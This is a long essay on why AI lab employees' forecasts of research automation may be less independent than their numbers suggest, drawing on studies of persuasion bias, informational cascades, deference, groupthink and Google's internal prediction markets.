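Lab researchers might do better than these students, since students with higher grades and reasoning scores made the mistake less often. But the students had a diagram showing where every number came from. Lab researchers have no such record of who told whom, so to avoid double counting they have to ask colleagues where they heard something.

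### One well-connected colleague

Repeated conversations can make the problem worse. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who fail to account for possible repetition in what they hear, an error called persuasion bias. In the model, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected she is as well as how accurate she is.

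Suppose Ines talks regularly to three colleagues who never talk to one another. All four begin with independent and equally reliable forecasts of when AI research will be automated: 2028 for Ines, and 2032, 2036 and 2040 for the others. The best combined forecast is the average, 2034. Each week, everyone changes their forecast to the average of their own and the ones they hear.

| | Ines | First colleague | Second colleague | Third colleague |
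|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2028 | 2032 | 2036 | 2040 |
| After one week | 2034 | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 |
| After two weeks | 2032.5 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 |
| In the long run | 2032.8 | 2032.8 | 2032.8 | 2032.8 |

After one week Ines has heard everyone and holds the best forecast, so the others should adopt it. Instead they average it with forecasts that already include her original 2028. Ines, in turn, hears forecasts from all three colleagues that include her 2028, and she treats it as new information. Her first forecast ends up with 40% of the weight in the group's opinion, and each colleague's with 20%, although she started with no more information than they did.

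If Ines had 99 such colleagues, her first forecast would make up about a third of the final consensus. Although the group began with a hundred independent forecasts, that consensus would be only about as accurate as the average of eight or nine. Real offices have more than one hub, and people don't keep revising their forecasts by a fixed rule, so the example shows only how the distortion works.

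DeMarzo and colleagues also found that opinions on many separate issues converge to a single left-right spectrum. If this happened at a lab, you could guess a colleague's views on safety and regulation from her timeline. An outsider would then learn little more from agreement on all three subjects than from agreement on one.

### What groups fail to mention

Discussion spreads some facts much better than others. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. The full evidence favored candidate A, who had eight good points, while B and C had four each. When every member read all the evidence, 67% of members preferred A before the discussion, and 83% of groups chose A afterward.

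Other groups had a hidden profile, in which the best choice becomes clear only if members share what each of them alone knows. Each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. No two members read the same good points, so together they still had the full case for A. Before the discussion 25% of members preferred A, and afterwards 24% of the groups chose A, so the discussion did almost nothing to reveal the better candidate.

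Facts that everyone knows come up more often in discussion, partly because more people can mention them. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of 3,189 groups. The groups mentioned much more of the information that everyone had than of the information that only one member had, a difference of about two standard deviations. When the information needed to find the best answer was split among members (a "hidden profile"), groups were eight times less likely to find it than when every member had all the information. Communicating by computer made no difference, so moving a discussion to Slack would probably not solve the problem.

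Fifty people at a lab might know that a model completed a research project, while only one engineer knows that it had failed the same project nineteen times before. If she mentions the failures, the likelihood ratio of the demonstration might fall from 3 to 1.2. A forecaster who began at 10% should then move to about 12%, rather than the 25% that the success alone would justify. But the failures are less likely to come up than the success, because only she can mention them. The neglected evidence could also favor fast progress, for instance if the best evidence for it is known only to a small team on a secret project. The experiments probably overstate the problem for colleagues who know one another well, because such colleagues can ask whoever is likely to know.

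### Google's prediction markets

Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, studied Google employees' forecasts about their own company. A prediction market lets people trade claims that pay out if a certain event happens, so a claim's price roughly estimates the event's probability. From April 2005 to September 2007, employees used an artificial currency called Goobles to bet on questions such as whether a project would finish on time, how many people would use Gmail and whether Google would open an office in Russia. Goobles turned into raffle tickets, with a prize budget of $10,000 a quarter. The markets drew 70,706 trades from 1,463 people across 270 markets. Programmers and people who followed email lists on investing or poker were over-represented among the traders. Cowgill worked at Google and had helped to create the markets.

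For every trade, the researchers compared the buyer with the seller to see which of them had more colleagues nearby who already held the same claim. Distance between desks was one of the strongest predictors of whether people traded alike. When a colleague ten feet away had bet on an outcome, a person was 12% to 20% more likely to take the same side. The effect weakened with distance across a floor, and people on different floors of one building agreed no more than people in different cities. A five-foot partition between desks made no difference. Employees also traded alike if they consulted each other about work, shared email lists or worked in the same part of the organisation, but these links mattered less, and friendship was not a strong predictor.

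Google's American staff changed offices about every 90 days, so the researchers could test whether sitting together made people agree or similar people were simply seated together. People's trades matched the positions of colleagues who sat near them at the time or had done so three months earlier, but hardly matched the positions of people who would sit near them three months later. If neighbours agreed because similar people chose or were assigned nearby desks, future neighbours should already have agreed. This suggests that sitting together caused people's opinions to converge.

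The markets also overpriced outcomes that were good for Google by about 10 percentage points. In markets with two possible outcomes, traders paid prices that implied a 46% chance of the better one, but those bets won only 20% of the time. The bias came entirely from questions whose answers depended mostly on Google's own staff, such as deadlines, product quality and office openings, and not from questions about demand or outside events. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since Google's share price more than tripled during the study.

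New employees were more optimistic than others. The optimistic bias was 4.4 percentage points larger after a day on which Google's shares had done 2% better than usual, although the effect soon wore off. A rising share price can lift the mood of a whole company at once and make many people's forecasts too hopeful on the same day.

### How far does this carry over to AI forecasts?

OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 resembles the questions on which Google's staff were too hopeful, because it is a deadline for the company's own work. The labs also have many new employees. According to Nolan, Zeki found that research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. At those rates, at least 60% of such staff at Anthropic and 49% at OpenAI have been there for less than a year. However, most of Google's recruits at the time came straight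 from university, whereas the labs also hire experienced researchers, who have seen more deadlines slip.

Google's questions closed within a quarter, so traders soon learned whether they had been right, and their optimism shrank as the study went on. Forecasts for 2028 don't offer such quick feedback. Desk location may also matter less at an AI lab than it did at Google. Cowgill and colleagues point out that many of the markets concerned matters outside people's main jobs, which may explain why casual conversation with neighbours mattered more than working relationships. AI progress is central to a lab researcher's job, so opinions about it may spread mainly through project teams and chat channels.

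The study gives reason to suspect that lab employees are too optimistic about their own company's deadlines, and that those who sit or work together are less independent than their number suggests. It can't be used to estimate ρ for a frontier lab, because employees who make the same trades don't necessarily make the same errors. It also provides no way to convert ten percentage points of optimism into years.

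### When talking makes forecasts better

Google's markets also corrected mistakes. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) found that people working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet on the optimistic side. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more profit, and well-informed employees from outside the project helped push prices back to a realistic level. By the end of the period, the optimism had essentially disappeared. The markets' forecasts were also more accurate than those of the experts Google had asked to help design the questions.

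Staff trading in Google's prediction market were willing to bet against their managers. For six quarters in a row, Google failed to hire a senior executive for a new project, as the traders had predicted. At a company-wide meeting, an executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Managers then changed their plans and filled the post that quarter. But a prediction market rewards people for disagreeing when they are right, and they may get no such reward when they talk at lunch or on Slack.

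Ordinary conversation can make colleagues' forecasts more accurate but less independent. Suppose 25 employees each hold different evidence, and each one's forecast typically misses by five years. If they all adopt the average of their forecasts, it will typically miss by one year. An outsider then hears the same date 25 times. That date is a single opinion, but it is as informative as 25 independent forecasts from before the discussion. If they had all adopted their most talkative colleague's date instead, the outsider would still hear one date 25 times, but it would typically miss by five years. The outsider can't tell the two cases apart without knowing what each employee thought before they talked.

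## When do people follow others against their own evidence?

Colleagues who talk can share their evidence, but people often see only what others have decided, such as when a name appears under an open letter or a respected researcher posts that a claim is correct. Someone who has seen several such decisions may reasonably go along with them even if her own evidence suggests they are wrong. If everyone after her does the same for the same reason, they are in an informational cascade, and their agreement adds no evidence.

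In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modelled how cascades start and why they break. Abhijit Banerjee independently reached a similar conclusion in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992). The people in both models reason correctly and have no desire to fit in.

### A cascade, person by person

Suppose employees of a lab say publicly, one after another, whether they think AI will automate the lab's research by 2030. Before anyone runs a test, yes and no are equally likely. Each employee then runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three, and the tests are independent given the true answer. Each employee hears the earlier answers but doesn't see anyone else's test result.

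- Maya speaks first. She has only her own test to go on, so her answer reveals its result.
- Tom speaks second. If his test agrees with Maya's answer, he repeats it. If it disagrees, the two tests cancel out and he tosses a coin.
- Ruth speaks third. If Maya and Tom gave different answers, their tests cancel out and Ruth relies on her own. If both said yes, she says yes whatever her test shows.

Ruth's last step follows from Bayes' rule. Maya's yes makes the odds 2:1 in favour of yes. Tom's yes is weaker evidence, because he may have tossed a coin. He says yes with probability 5/6 if yes is the right answer and 2/3 if it is wrong, so his yes multiplies the odds by 1.25, to 2.5:1. If Ruth's test result is no, it halves the odds to 1.25:1, which still favours yes. She will therefore say yes whatever her result, so nobody can learn it from her answer. The fourth employee faces the same odds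 of 2.5:1 and also says yes whatever their own result, as does every later employee.

If Maya and Tom disagree, the process starts again with Ruth and the person after her. A cascade soon begins:

| People who have spoken | Cascade on the right answer | No cascade yet | Cascade on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| 4 | 68% | 5% | 27% |
| 10 | 71% | 0.05% | 29% |

In the long run the group settles on the right answer about 71% of the time (10/14). One employee who ignored everyone else would be right 67% of the time, so the group gains very little from its size. If 101 employees wrote down their test results and took the majority, they would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Together they have almost conclusive evidence, but they never reveal most of it.

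An outsider who hears a thousand yeses in a row should put the probability that yes is correct at 71%, the same as after the first two. The yeses raise the odds from even to 2.5 to 1. One test doubles the odds, so the thousand yeses together are worth about 1.3 tests.

Banerjee gives an example in which the loss is even greater. A hundred people choose between two restaurants. Going by reputation, A has a 51% chance of being the better one and B has a 49% chance. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels the first person's tip for A, so the second person goes by reputation and also chooses A. The second person would have chosen A with either tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision as the second,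 as does everyone after. All hundred people end up at A, although their tips taken together strongly favour B.

### How little it takes to break a cascade

One piece of weak evidence can end a cascade, even one involving thousands of people. Suppose the lab circulates the result of a further test, which is right only 60% of the time, and the result is no. The odds on yes fall from 2.5:1 to about 1.7:1. The next employee will now answer according to her own test, so her answer provides evidence again. The number of people who said yes before the news makes no difference, because only the first two yeses provided any evidence.

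Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much public news helps when each private signal is right 75% of the time. Without public news, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 81%. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 86%, and ten per thousand raise it to 98%. Each public signal is assumed to be as reliable as a private one and independent of the rest.

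Their real-life examples are less conclusive. In one New Mexico village with 84 corn growers, the share planting a new hybrid corn went from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old corn, but the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer this as a possible case of a mistaken cascade that reversed. But the growers had eaten the corn by then, so they may simply have learned from experience.

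### What people do in experiments

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with two urns. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held one "a" and two "b"s. The experimenters picked an urn at random, and six participants each drew a ball in private and put it back. A single draw pointed to the right urn two times in three. The participants then announced their guesses in turn and earned $2 for a correct one. In the basic version, the draws made a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming to others' reports, as sometimes happens in a career. They also observed substantial cascades.

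People can all choose the same thing without being in a cascade. Herding is any convergence of behaviour or stated opinion, whether it comes from copying, career concerns or shared evidence. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) separated cascades from other herding by measuring what private evidence would change a person's choice. Eight participants each received a random number between −10 and 10. They chose in turn between option A, which paid if the numbers added up to more than zero, and option B, which paid if they did not. Before seeing their own number, each participant named the lowest number at which they would choose A.

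A participant who named −10 would choose A whatever her number was, so she was in a cascade. One who named −6 would probably choose A too, but a very low number would still have made her choose B, so her choice of A gave a little evidence by showing that her number was not that low. Uniform behaviour and true cascades each occurred in roughly a third of the rounds. Outsiders who hear lab employees agree know less than the experimenters did, because they hear only what each employee says and don't know what evidence would have led that employee to say something else.

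#### Do people follow others too rarely?

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 cascade experiments. When participants would have done better to follow others against their own signal, most did not. On average, they gave up their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2:1, although any odds above 1:1 should have been enough.

In a comment on that paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found that it had exaggerated the problem. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the draws that happened to occur, whereas the participants knew the true reliability. The comment used the true figures and a slightly different set of 13 experiments, with 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. When following others was the better choice, people did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and they earned 87%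 of what they could have earned. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time. The average person gave up a private signal when the odds against it reached about 1.6:1, a lower threshold than Weizsäcker had estimated. People still trusted themselves too much, but they learned from others moderately well.

This stubbornness costs the individual money but helps everyone who comes later. Suppose that after Maya and Tom have both said yes, colleagues whose own tests say no go along only 60% of the time. Each further yes then has a probability of 0.87 if yes is right and 0.73 if it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds that yes is right by about 1.2. Ten more in a row multiply those odds by more than five, whereas in a strict cascade they would not change them at all. March and Ziegelmeyer's *Altruistic Observational Learning* found the same benefit in an experiment,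 where long cascades built up substantial public information and raised participants' earnings. People also stuck to their own signals more often when later participants could see their choices, at least when they stood to gain only moderately from following the others.

#### The best-informed people may follow too readily

March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, found the opposite mistake among people with unusually good evidence, who sometimes followed others against it. These participants had private signals that were right 86% of the time, and they watched a series of guesses by people whose signals were right 67% of the time and who could see the earlier guesses. However long the series, it reflected at most two private signals. Two such signals multiply the odds by 4, while one of the better signals multiplies them by 6, so the well-informed participants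 should always have trusted their own signal.

Yet once the guesses against their own signal outnumbered those for it by four or more, the average well-informed participant followed the majority. Well-informed participants lost so much by doing this that they would have done better without seeing anyone else's guess. Participants overall divided almost equally into successful learners, people who tended to follow others too much, and people who trusted their own signals too much.

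This mistake may harm a lab more than ordinary stubbornness does. An engineer who is the only one to know that a model failed nineteen times before its celebrated success has better evidence than most of her colleagues. But if dozens of them have shortened their timelines because of that success, she may conclude that so many people can't have overlooked something important. That many people can overlook it if most of them are reacting to one another.

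### When people give numbers

A timeline forecast is a date or a probability, so it is more like a numerical estimate than a guess about an urn. *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing, 2011) describes an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, answered six factual questions about geography and crime in Switzerland, giving five successive estimates for each. Between estimates, some students saw the average of their group's answers, some saw every answer in their group, and others saw nothing. Students earned money for accurate answers.

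When students saw other people's answers, their estimates became more similar and they grew more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become more accurate. They had received no new facts about Switzerland, only one another's guesses. An observer who arrived at the fifth round might have taken the narrow range of confident estimates for a sign of accuracy.

*Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that the effect of seeing other people's estimates depends on who sees whose. Its 1,360 online participants, in groups of 40, estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar, then revised their estimates twice. In some groups, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw the average of their contacts' estimates. These groups' average estimates became more accurate, because people with more accurate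 first estimates tended to revise them less.

In other groups, people were connected only through one central person. The group's average moved towards that person's estimate, which made it more accurate when the estimate lay in the direction of the truth and less accurate otherwise. Ines held the same central position in the earlier example of persuasion bias.

The two studies are not fully consistent. The Zurich students who saw every answer all had equal influence, so a dominant central person can't explain why they failed to improve. Their groups of twelve may have been too small to show a modest gain reliably.

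Equal contact among a lab's employees helps only if the better forecasters stick to their own forecasts. They may not know that they are better, because a forecast for 2028 can't be checked until then. A chief scientist whose messages reach the whole company is also much like the person at the centre of Becker, Brackbill and Centola's network.

### Could a cascade start inside an AI lab?

The cascade model assumes that people decide one after another and can see earlier decisions. An open letter with a growing list of signatures roughly fits this model, as does a thread of replies under a colleague's post, but an anonymous poll that everyone answers before seeing the results doesn't. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, people don't have to decide strictly one at a time, as long as their decisions are sequential enough.

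They also show that the order of speaking matters. If the first person's private signal is slightly better than everyone else's, the second person does best to follow it, and so does everyone after her, so their agreement reflects only one signal. If the first signal is slightly worse, the second person relies on her own, and later people can learn from both. When no one sets the order, the best-informed people will probably speak first, because they have the least to gain from waiting. A lab could therefore learn more by asking junior staff for their forecasts before senior staff.

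In the model, Maya's colleagues hear a no as clearly as a yes, but an open letter shows only who signed. A letter with a hundred signatures looks the same whether 20 colleagues declined to sign or 2,000 did. Someone deciding whether to sign may therefore think her colleagues' evidence is more one-sided than it is.

#### Yes, no or 67%

Maya, Tom and Ruth could also say only yes or no, and this limit alone hides much of the evidence. If they stated probabilities, Maya would say 67% after her test gave a yes. Tom would then say 80% if his test also gave a yes and 50% if it gave a no. After hearing 80% from Tom, Ruth would say 89% if her test gave a yes and 67% if it gave a no. In the original example she would have said yes either way, but now everyone could tell her test result from her answer. All 101 employees could add their evidence in this way, and the last could draw on every test.

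Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by In Ho Lee that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, the group will generally converge on the right one. In Banerjee's full model, people have a continuous range and still go wrong, but only because a near miss isn't rewarded. A timeline forecast that is a few months off is, for most purposes, almost as useful as a perfect one. A researcher who says "March 2029, but I would have said 2027 without last week's failed run" shares nearly all her evidence. If she and her colleagues round their forecasts to "before 2030", each forecast becomes a yes-or-no answer.

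#### Reasons and new results

Unlike people in the model, most colleagues can ask one another for reasons. If Ruth could ask Tom why he said yes, she would find out whether he had run a successful test or tossed a coin. But secrecy sometimes prevents colleagues from asking. OpenAI staff working on o1 could not discuss it with colleagues outside the project. Much like Ruth, one of those colleagues might have noticed that people on the project were becoming more excited without being able to ask why.

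Even when people talk, they may pass on conclusions without the evidence behind them. Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*, let participants see what the previous person had chosen, what that person advised, or both. In theory the advice and the action carried the same information, but participants were more willing to follow the advice. People in cascade experiments usually give too little weight to others' actions, so advice may partly correct that mistake, but it may also give a confident colleague more influence than her evidence justifies.

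Finally, nobody in the basic model finds out whether the earlier answers were right. The same is true of staff who forecast the automation of research by 2030, but they see new models and test results every few months. Each result can break a cascade, because it gives staff evidence besides one another's opinions. Repeated results are less helpful if they share a flaw. For example, ten tests of well-defined tasks won't correct a mistaken belief that success on such tasks leads quickly to success in open-ended research.

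A strict cascade is therefore most plausible when employees publicly endorse a simple claim one after another and give no reasons. It is much less plausible within a research team whose members exchange probabilities, argue about results and run their own experiments. Such a team may share errors or follow its leader, but its members' opinions still reflect at least some of their own evidence. Hubinger publicly endorsed Coxon after Coxon spoke, but that order is weak evidence that he followed Coxon, because as Anthropic's head of alignment science he must have had plenty of evidence of his own.

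### Whom do people defer to on AI timelines?

Deference means adopting another person's view because they hold it, without checking the reasons. It can spread a forecast even without a strict cascade. In the October 2022 post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of the people who stated timelines had worked them out themselves. The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement with many members who work on AI safety. Clarke thought people might be treating each other's views as independent when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke feared that people would become overconfident because they kept hearing the same views, and that groups of friends would settle on similar dates without good reason.

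One reader of the post described a chain of this kind. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the reader that AI would soon reach a certain threshold, and said they had heard it from smart people they trusted. The reader asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others, and eventually traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen or so people had amounted to one source. By the reader's account, Hassabis was right, and AI reached the threshold about a year later.

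As a remedy, Clarke recommended that people who state a timeline say whom they defer to and how, and that people who ask for one also ask where it came from. In one of Clarke's sample answers, the speaker simply defers to Ajeya Cotra because she has apparently thought about the question more than anyone else. Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had written a long report estimating when transformative AI would arrive.

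Another reader thought giving reasons would not always help. A listener who hears that AI is a certain number of years away "because" of some technical facts may believe the facts persuaded her, when she is using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. She may also never hear the counterarguments.

The post came with a survey asking people whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Anyone could respond, and 91 people did that month, all users of the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong, a related forum on reasoning and AI. Clarke published the results in March 2023 as *Deference on AI timelines*.

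The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondent's own independent impression, each at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all prominent writers on the risks of AI, came next. The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments, so three of the five people named most often were not fully independent of one another.

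The many respondents who named themselves may have been less independent than they thought. One commenter suggested that people like to say they have worked out their own view, and may prefer not to admit, even to themselves, that they haven't. Another said that even when they thought they had their own view, forecasts by Cotra and Kokotajlo had largely shaped it, although they would have given those forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time. The survey also didn't define how much checking someone must do before a view they took from others counts as independent, so respondents may have used different standards.

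The survey covers the AI safety community, not the staff of frontier labs. Its respondents chose to take part, may not have been typical even of the two forums, and answered before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Lab employees can test unreleased models themselves, which may make them less likely to defer. But they may defer more because they know which colleagues have seen the most secret results.

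The two groups do listen to some of the same people. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI when the survey ran, and he later helped write *AI 2027*, which many people inside the AI companies read in 2025. Someone who hears short timelines from both lab staff and members of the AI safety community may therefore be hearing some of the same sources twice.

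## Do leaders and group loyalty bring staff into line?

People who defer to Cotra or Hassabis usually do so because they think that person knows better. Employees may also echo their own leaders because agreement helps their careers or because voicing doubt feels disloyal. The best-known theory of such conformity is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for poor decisions that groups make because they strive for unanimity.

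Janis built the theory in the early 1970s from four American policy disasters, among them the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War, and compared them with two successes. In his model, certain conditions make the members of a group want agreement too much. Symptoms follow, then faulty decision-making and, probably, a bad outcome. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out the parts of the model:

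| Conditions | Symptoms | Faults in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A close-knit group | Illusion of invulnerability | Too few alternatives considered |
| Isolation from outsiders | Belief in the group's own morality | Too few objectives considered |
| A leader who pushes a preferred option | Explaining away warnings | No second look at the preferred option |
| No methodical way of deciding | Stereotyped views of opponents | No second look at rejected options |
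| Members with similar backgrounds and beliefs | Self-censorship | Poor search for information |
| An outside threat, and little hope of a better plan than the leader's | Illusion of unanimity | Biased reading of information |
| Low self-esteem after failures or moral dilemmas | Pressure on dissenters | No plan for what might go wrong |
| | Members who shield the group from bad news | |

Suppose a chief scientist opens a planning meeting by saying that AI will automate the lab's research by March 2028. An engineer who expects 2035 keeps quiet, and so do three others with similar doubts. Each takes the others' silence for agreement, and the team cancels a five-year project. The meeting would show two symptoms of groupthink, self-censorship and an illusion of unanimity, but Janis would not have called it groupthink on that evidence alone. He required practically all the symptoms, along with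 the conditions that lead to groupthink and the resulting faults in the decision.

### How the theory has done in tests

Janis thought groupthink could occur only in a close-knit group. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found little support for this. In three of the studies, members of close-knit groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Perhaps people find it easier to disagree with colleagues they know. A separate analysis of nine studies found no overall link between a group's closeness and the quality of its decisions. But the experiments may not have created real closeness. In one, the researchers tried to create it just by telling half the groups that their members were compatible.

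The evidence about leaders is stronger. In a 1977 experiment, Flowers trained some leaders of student teams to press for their own solution to a crisis at a school, and others to invite ideas. Teams whose leaders invited ideas proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, whether or not the members already knew one another. Leana found in 1985 that teams tended to go along with a directive leader who stated a preference early, but members of these teams privately agreed with their team's solution less than members of other teams did.

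Aldag and Fuller point out that part of the finding about leaders is true almost by definition. A team whose leader discourages discussion of alternatives will discuss fewer of them. They also note that no study had tested the whole model, and that the experiments used students making hypothetical or simulated decisions. None of those students had a leader who would control their careers after the experiment, so the results may understate a real leader's influence.

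Historical case studies of groupthink have a different weakness. Most researchers chose decisions that had gone wrong and then looked for signs of groupthink, and people who know that a decision failed tend to assume that the process was bad. Critics could make the same mistake with lab forecasts. If 2028 passes without an automated researcher, they will probably find memos and times when staff kept quiet at OpenAI that look like groupthink, including some that would have seemed unremarkable if the forecast had come true.

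Reviewers draw different conclusions from this record. Esser counts ten well-documented historical cases and thinks groupthink theory is still a useful source of ideas. Aldag and Fuller find little support for the full model. In a later article, Aldag compared groupthink to the chupacabra, a legendary beast that people blame for dead livestock and failed crops.

Members of a group may agree in public without being convinced, which psychologists call compliance, or they may come to believe the group's view, which is called internalisation. McCauley re-examined six decisions that had been attributed to groupthink and concluded that two (the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) involved compliance and four involved internalisation. An outsider can learn more by asking lab employees in private if they are merely complying, but employees who have internalised a leader's forecast will sincerely give the same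 date in private.

### Reporting the manager's opinion back

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that ordinary performance pay can produce compliance even without a drive for unanimity. A firm wants its staff to work hard at finding things out, but it often has no objective way to check their reports, so a manager judges each report partly by whether it fits her own opinion. An employee who has some idea of that opinion can earn more by moving the report towards it. Prendergast argues that the firm's best choice is sometimes to give up performance pay, which protects honesty but gives staff less reason to make an effort.

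Even modest shading towards a leader's view can make a group's forecast much less accurate. Suppose a hundred employees each forecast a date, each typically misses by four years, and their errors are independent. Their average will typically miss by about five months. Now suppose each employee reports a date that gives 70% weight to her own estimate and 30% to the chief scientist's, which also typically misses by four years. The average of the reported dates will typically miss by about 1.2 years, which is only as accurate as the average of ten or eleven employees who report their own estimates unchanged.

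Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a firm with well-designed contracts can get both effort and honesty. Google's prediction markets encouraged honesty by rewarding traders for being right. Long-range forecasts are harder to reward this way, because until the forecast date a manager has little except her own opinion to judge them by.

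Labs mostly pay researchers for research rather than forecasts, which limits how far the theory applies. But managers have to judge which projects are promising, and their judgment depends partly on how soon they expect AI to do the work itself. A researcher who wants computing power for her project may therefore benefit from agreeing with the chief scientist's timeline, at least in her proposal.

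### When one person's denial encourages another's

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, modelled people who deceive themselves rather than their manager. Everyone in the model sees the same news, so they learn nothing from colleagues' choices and no informational cascade can start. They also gain nothing by conforming. But their expectations about the future affect how they feel now, so they are tempted to ignore bad news.

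Suppose Nadia and four colleagues share the results of a project equally. If all five press on, each gains 10 from a sound project or loses 10 from a flawed one. Each person who stops reduces everyone's gain or loss by 2. The effort of pressing on lowers that person's own payoff by 1. The project originally had an 80% chance of being sound, but all five have now seen a test showing it is flawed. Until the project ends, each also feels hope or dread worth a quarter of the result they expect.

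| | Nadia accepts the news and stops | Nadia ignores it and presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Her colleagues accept the news | 0 | −0.5 |
| Her colleagues ignore the news | −10 | −9.5 |

If her colleagues stop, Nadia does best to stop too. If she continued alone, her effort would reduce her payoff by 1 and she would eventually lose another 2, while the hope of gaining 10 would add only 2.5 in the meantime.

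If her colleagues press on, she will lose 8 whatever she does. If she accepts this, she loses another 2 to dread, for a total of −10. If she ignores the news as they do, she loses 1 to effort and eventually another 10, but meanwhile she feels hopeful. Because she knows that she tends to ignore bad news, she puts the chance of success back at 80% rather than 100%. She then expects an average gain of 6, and the hope is worth 1.5. Her total is −9.5, slightly better than the −10 from facing the facts. All five could therefore remain in denial, although each would be far better off if everyone stopped.

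Denial spreads here because colleagues who ignore the bad news make Nadia's real prospects worse, and so more painful to think about. If the project were still worth pursuing after the bad test, their persistence would help her. The news would then be less painful and she would find it easier to accept. Bénabou also gives the condition under which a group can settle into either realism or denial, for some strength of hope and dread:

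(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − a)(−L)

Here q is the chance of good news, H and L are the project's value after good and bad news, and 1 − a is the share of each person's result that depends on the others. In Nadia's case the left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the condition holds.

In a company, a leader's decisions usually affect an employee much more than the employee's decisions affect the leader. Bénabou shows that the leader's realism or denial will then spread down to staff, who in effect take their beliefs from the leader.

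He acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied this process within a whole firm. One of his better pieces of evidence is from the American housing bubble. Mid-level managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. They were risking their own money, so they probably believed what their industry was saying. They made worse decisions than the other two groups even though they worked closer to the mortgage market.

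It is less clear which way denial would push forecasts at an AI lab. An employee who owns shares might ignore signs that progress is slowing and expect powerful AI too early, while one who fears that AI will kill people might ignore signs that progress is speeding up and expect it too late. Wishful thinking therefore poorly explains why someone who is frightened by powerful AI would expect it soon. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction is not comforting, although some people may enjoy feeling that their work is momentous.

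### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

A lab's employees can unite quickly behind a leader, as OpenAI's staff did after the company's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. The dismissal surprised them. On Sunday evening they learned that the board had hired a second interim chief executive, according to Fortune (2023). Just before midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's former president.

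By then, employees had begun organising a letter to the board. They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought both men back. They also accused the board of putting OpenAI's mission at risk, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*.

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed the letter within about a day. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* gave an early count of more than 500 out of roughly 770. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

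Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted as a director to remove Altman, but PYMNTS reported that he signed too and publicly regretted his part in the board's actions. He may have signed because he had changed his mind about Altman, or because he had decided that holding the company together mattered more.

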